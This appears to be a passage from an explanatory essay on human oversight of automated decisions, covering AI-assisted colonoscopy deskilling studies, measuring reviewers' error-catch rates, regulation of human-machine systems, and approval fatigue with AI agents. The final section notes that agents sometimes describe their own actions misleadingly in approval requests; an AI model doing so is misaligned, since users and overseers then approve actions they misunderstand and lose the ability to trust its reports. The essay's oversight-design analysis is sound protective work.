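A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, examined how doctors performed without AI after using it routinely. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. After they had used it routinely, they found one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point drop.

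This observational study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)). Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection when doctors work without it.

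*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
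| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but neither group's results changed significantly after it. The higher final figure for inexperienced doctors mostly disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

The trial is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. Most of the doctors did only about 100 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few for skills to fade, and three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 after the AI was removed. The Polish finding is therefore a reason to keep checking for skill loss, though it does not establish that using AI causes it. A hospital could have doctors do some cases without AI every month to give them practice and check whether their results are getting worse.

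### How to measure a review

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. The bank could take applications it knows it should approve, change the program's recommendation to a refusal, and mix them with ordinary cases. It would have to intercept these refusals before the letters went out. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 60 percent, the estimate's margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

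The planted errors should resemble the program's real ones, since a reviewer who notices every misread payslip may overlook a bad forecast. They should also be rare compared with the real errors. If a program makes 1,000 recommendations a week and errs in 10 percent of them, planting ten more errors adds little to the 100 that reviewers already face. If it errs in 1 percent, planting ten doubles the number of errors and may make reviewers more alert than usual. The bank could plant one a week instead, but it would need almost two years to collect 100 results.

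The bank could estimate the false-override rate by asking experienced officers to reassess a random sample of cases without showing them the program's recommendation or the reviewer's decision.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. In signal detection theory, a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs is separate from her readiness to object. A common measure of that ability is:

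d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of correct outputs, while another catches 80 percent and wrongly overrides 15 percent. Both have a d′ of about 1.9, so they are about equally good at telling errors from correct outputs. But if the program errs in 10 percent of cases, the first reviewer lowers the error rate to 8.5 percent and the second raises it to 15.5 percent. Teaching the second reviewer more about payslips would not solve this problem, so the bank should tell her to demand stronger evidence before she overrides the program.

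Time per case is easy to record, but it works best as a warning that a review was too quick. An employee who confirms a refusal in ten seconds has not read a file that takes six minutes to read, but one who spends six minutes on it may have been thinking about something else. The bank can also check whether an employee has too many cases by comparing the share of errors she catches at the beginning and end of a shift.

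Finally, the bank should compare the reviewed decisions with the program's own on the same cases. MASAI's researchers could wait and count the interval cancers, but the bank can't learn by waiting whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them. Some would default, which would cost the bank money, but without these loans it can hardly tell whether its reviewers improve on the program's forecasts.

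### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof and colleagues want regulators to apply similar care to the whole human-machine system, including the screen, the training and the organisation around the reviewer. They would first require regulators, or at least the system's designers, to state what the person is there to do. Green would first ask whether an agency should use an algorithm at all, while Crootof and colleagues focus mainly on making the human and the machine work together.

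The US railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, has been cited as a model. Its rules for technology that automatically stops a train to prevent an accident require designers to allow for operators' imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. Designers must also give operators enough warning before they have to act, and timely feedback about what the system is doing and why. The rules specify that displays should use no more than seven colours and put urgent information in the centre of the operator's view.

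Railway companies must also keep hazard logs and record their assumptions about human performance, so that people can later compare those assumptions with experience. If a bank had to do the same, it might record that it expects employees to catch 60 percent of wrong refusals. A regulator could then ask what percentage they actually caught.

During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, an instrument showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no sensor measured how much water covered the reactor's core. Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring some applicants for construction permits to submit control-room designs that reflected the latest knowledge about how people work with machines. The regulation is general, but its accompanying 563-page guidelines cover displays, alarms and workstations.

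Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that such expensive regulation may be less justified when mistakes don't threaten lives. A lender probably doesn't need rules about the number of colours on a screen. The requirement to record assumptions and check them would cost much less, and it would reveal when a reviewer's signature was useless, even if the lender had designed the screen well.

They also criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for dividing duties between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it, leaving nobody responsible for the combination. The adopted Act addresses part of this criticism by placing duties on the organisation that uses the system. But a provider can still supply a good screen, and a bank a trained employee, without either of them testing how many of the system's errors the employee catches.

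### When software agents ask for approval

Millions of people who use AI agents could soon be in the same position as the bank employee. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. Many pause for the user's approval before taking certain actions. This puts the user in the loop, and she has real causal power because she can refuse.

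The other conditions are harder to meet. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that users receive too much information, too quickly, to follow. Users also have to oversee the agent while trying to get their own work done, and these goals conflict. After repeated requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls "approval fatigue".

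Mitchell and colleagues draw on users' own accounts and on studies of programmers. Some experienced programmers in these studies treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. This evidence makes the decline believable, but developers can't use it to predict how many requests a user can handle before she stops reading them.

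Users could spend more time on each approval request if agents sent fewer, more important ones. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times in an afternoon, and two of the actions would do serious damage. A user who spends five seconds on each request spends about eight minutes. If the agent asked only five times, she could spend 100 seconds on each in the same eight minutes. If those five included both dangerous actions, she would also have much more reason to expect trouble.

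The developer has to make sure that the reviewer sees the dangerous actions. An agent that decides which of its own actions need review may overlook a danger, so a fixed rule is probably safer, such as requiring approval for every payment, every deletion that the user can't undo, and every release of private data. The agent could do its other work on copies of the user's files, where mistakes are easy to undo. Even then, two steps that are harmless separately can do harm together, as when an agent copies a customer list into a folder and later publishes the folder.

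An approval request should show what the agent will do. Agents sometimes describe their own behaviour misleadingly, so even a careful user who reads only the agent's summary may approve an action they misunderstand. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, could display the amount and recipient of a payment, or the names of the files the agent is about to delete.

Careless approvals may also affect later systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight can reinforce itself when developers train models on users' responses. If a user approves a reckless deletion without reading the request, her approval could become evidence that the deletion was acceptable.

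Developers could test whether sending users fewer requests helps them refuse the bad ones, the way a bank tests its reviewers. They could occasionally insert a request that the user should refuse, block the action whatever she answers, and compare how many users refuse it as one of 100 requests and as one of five.
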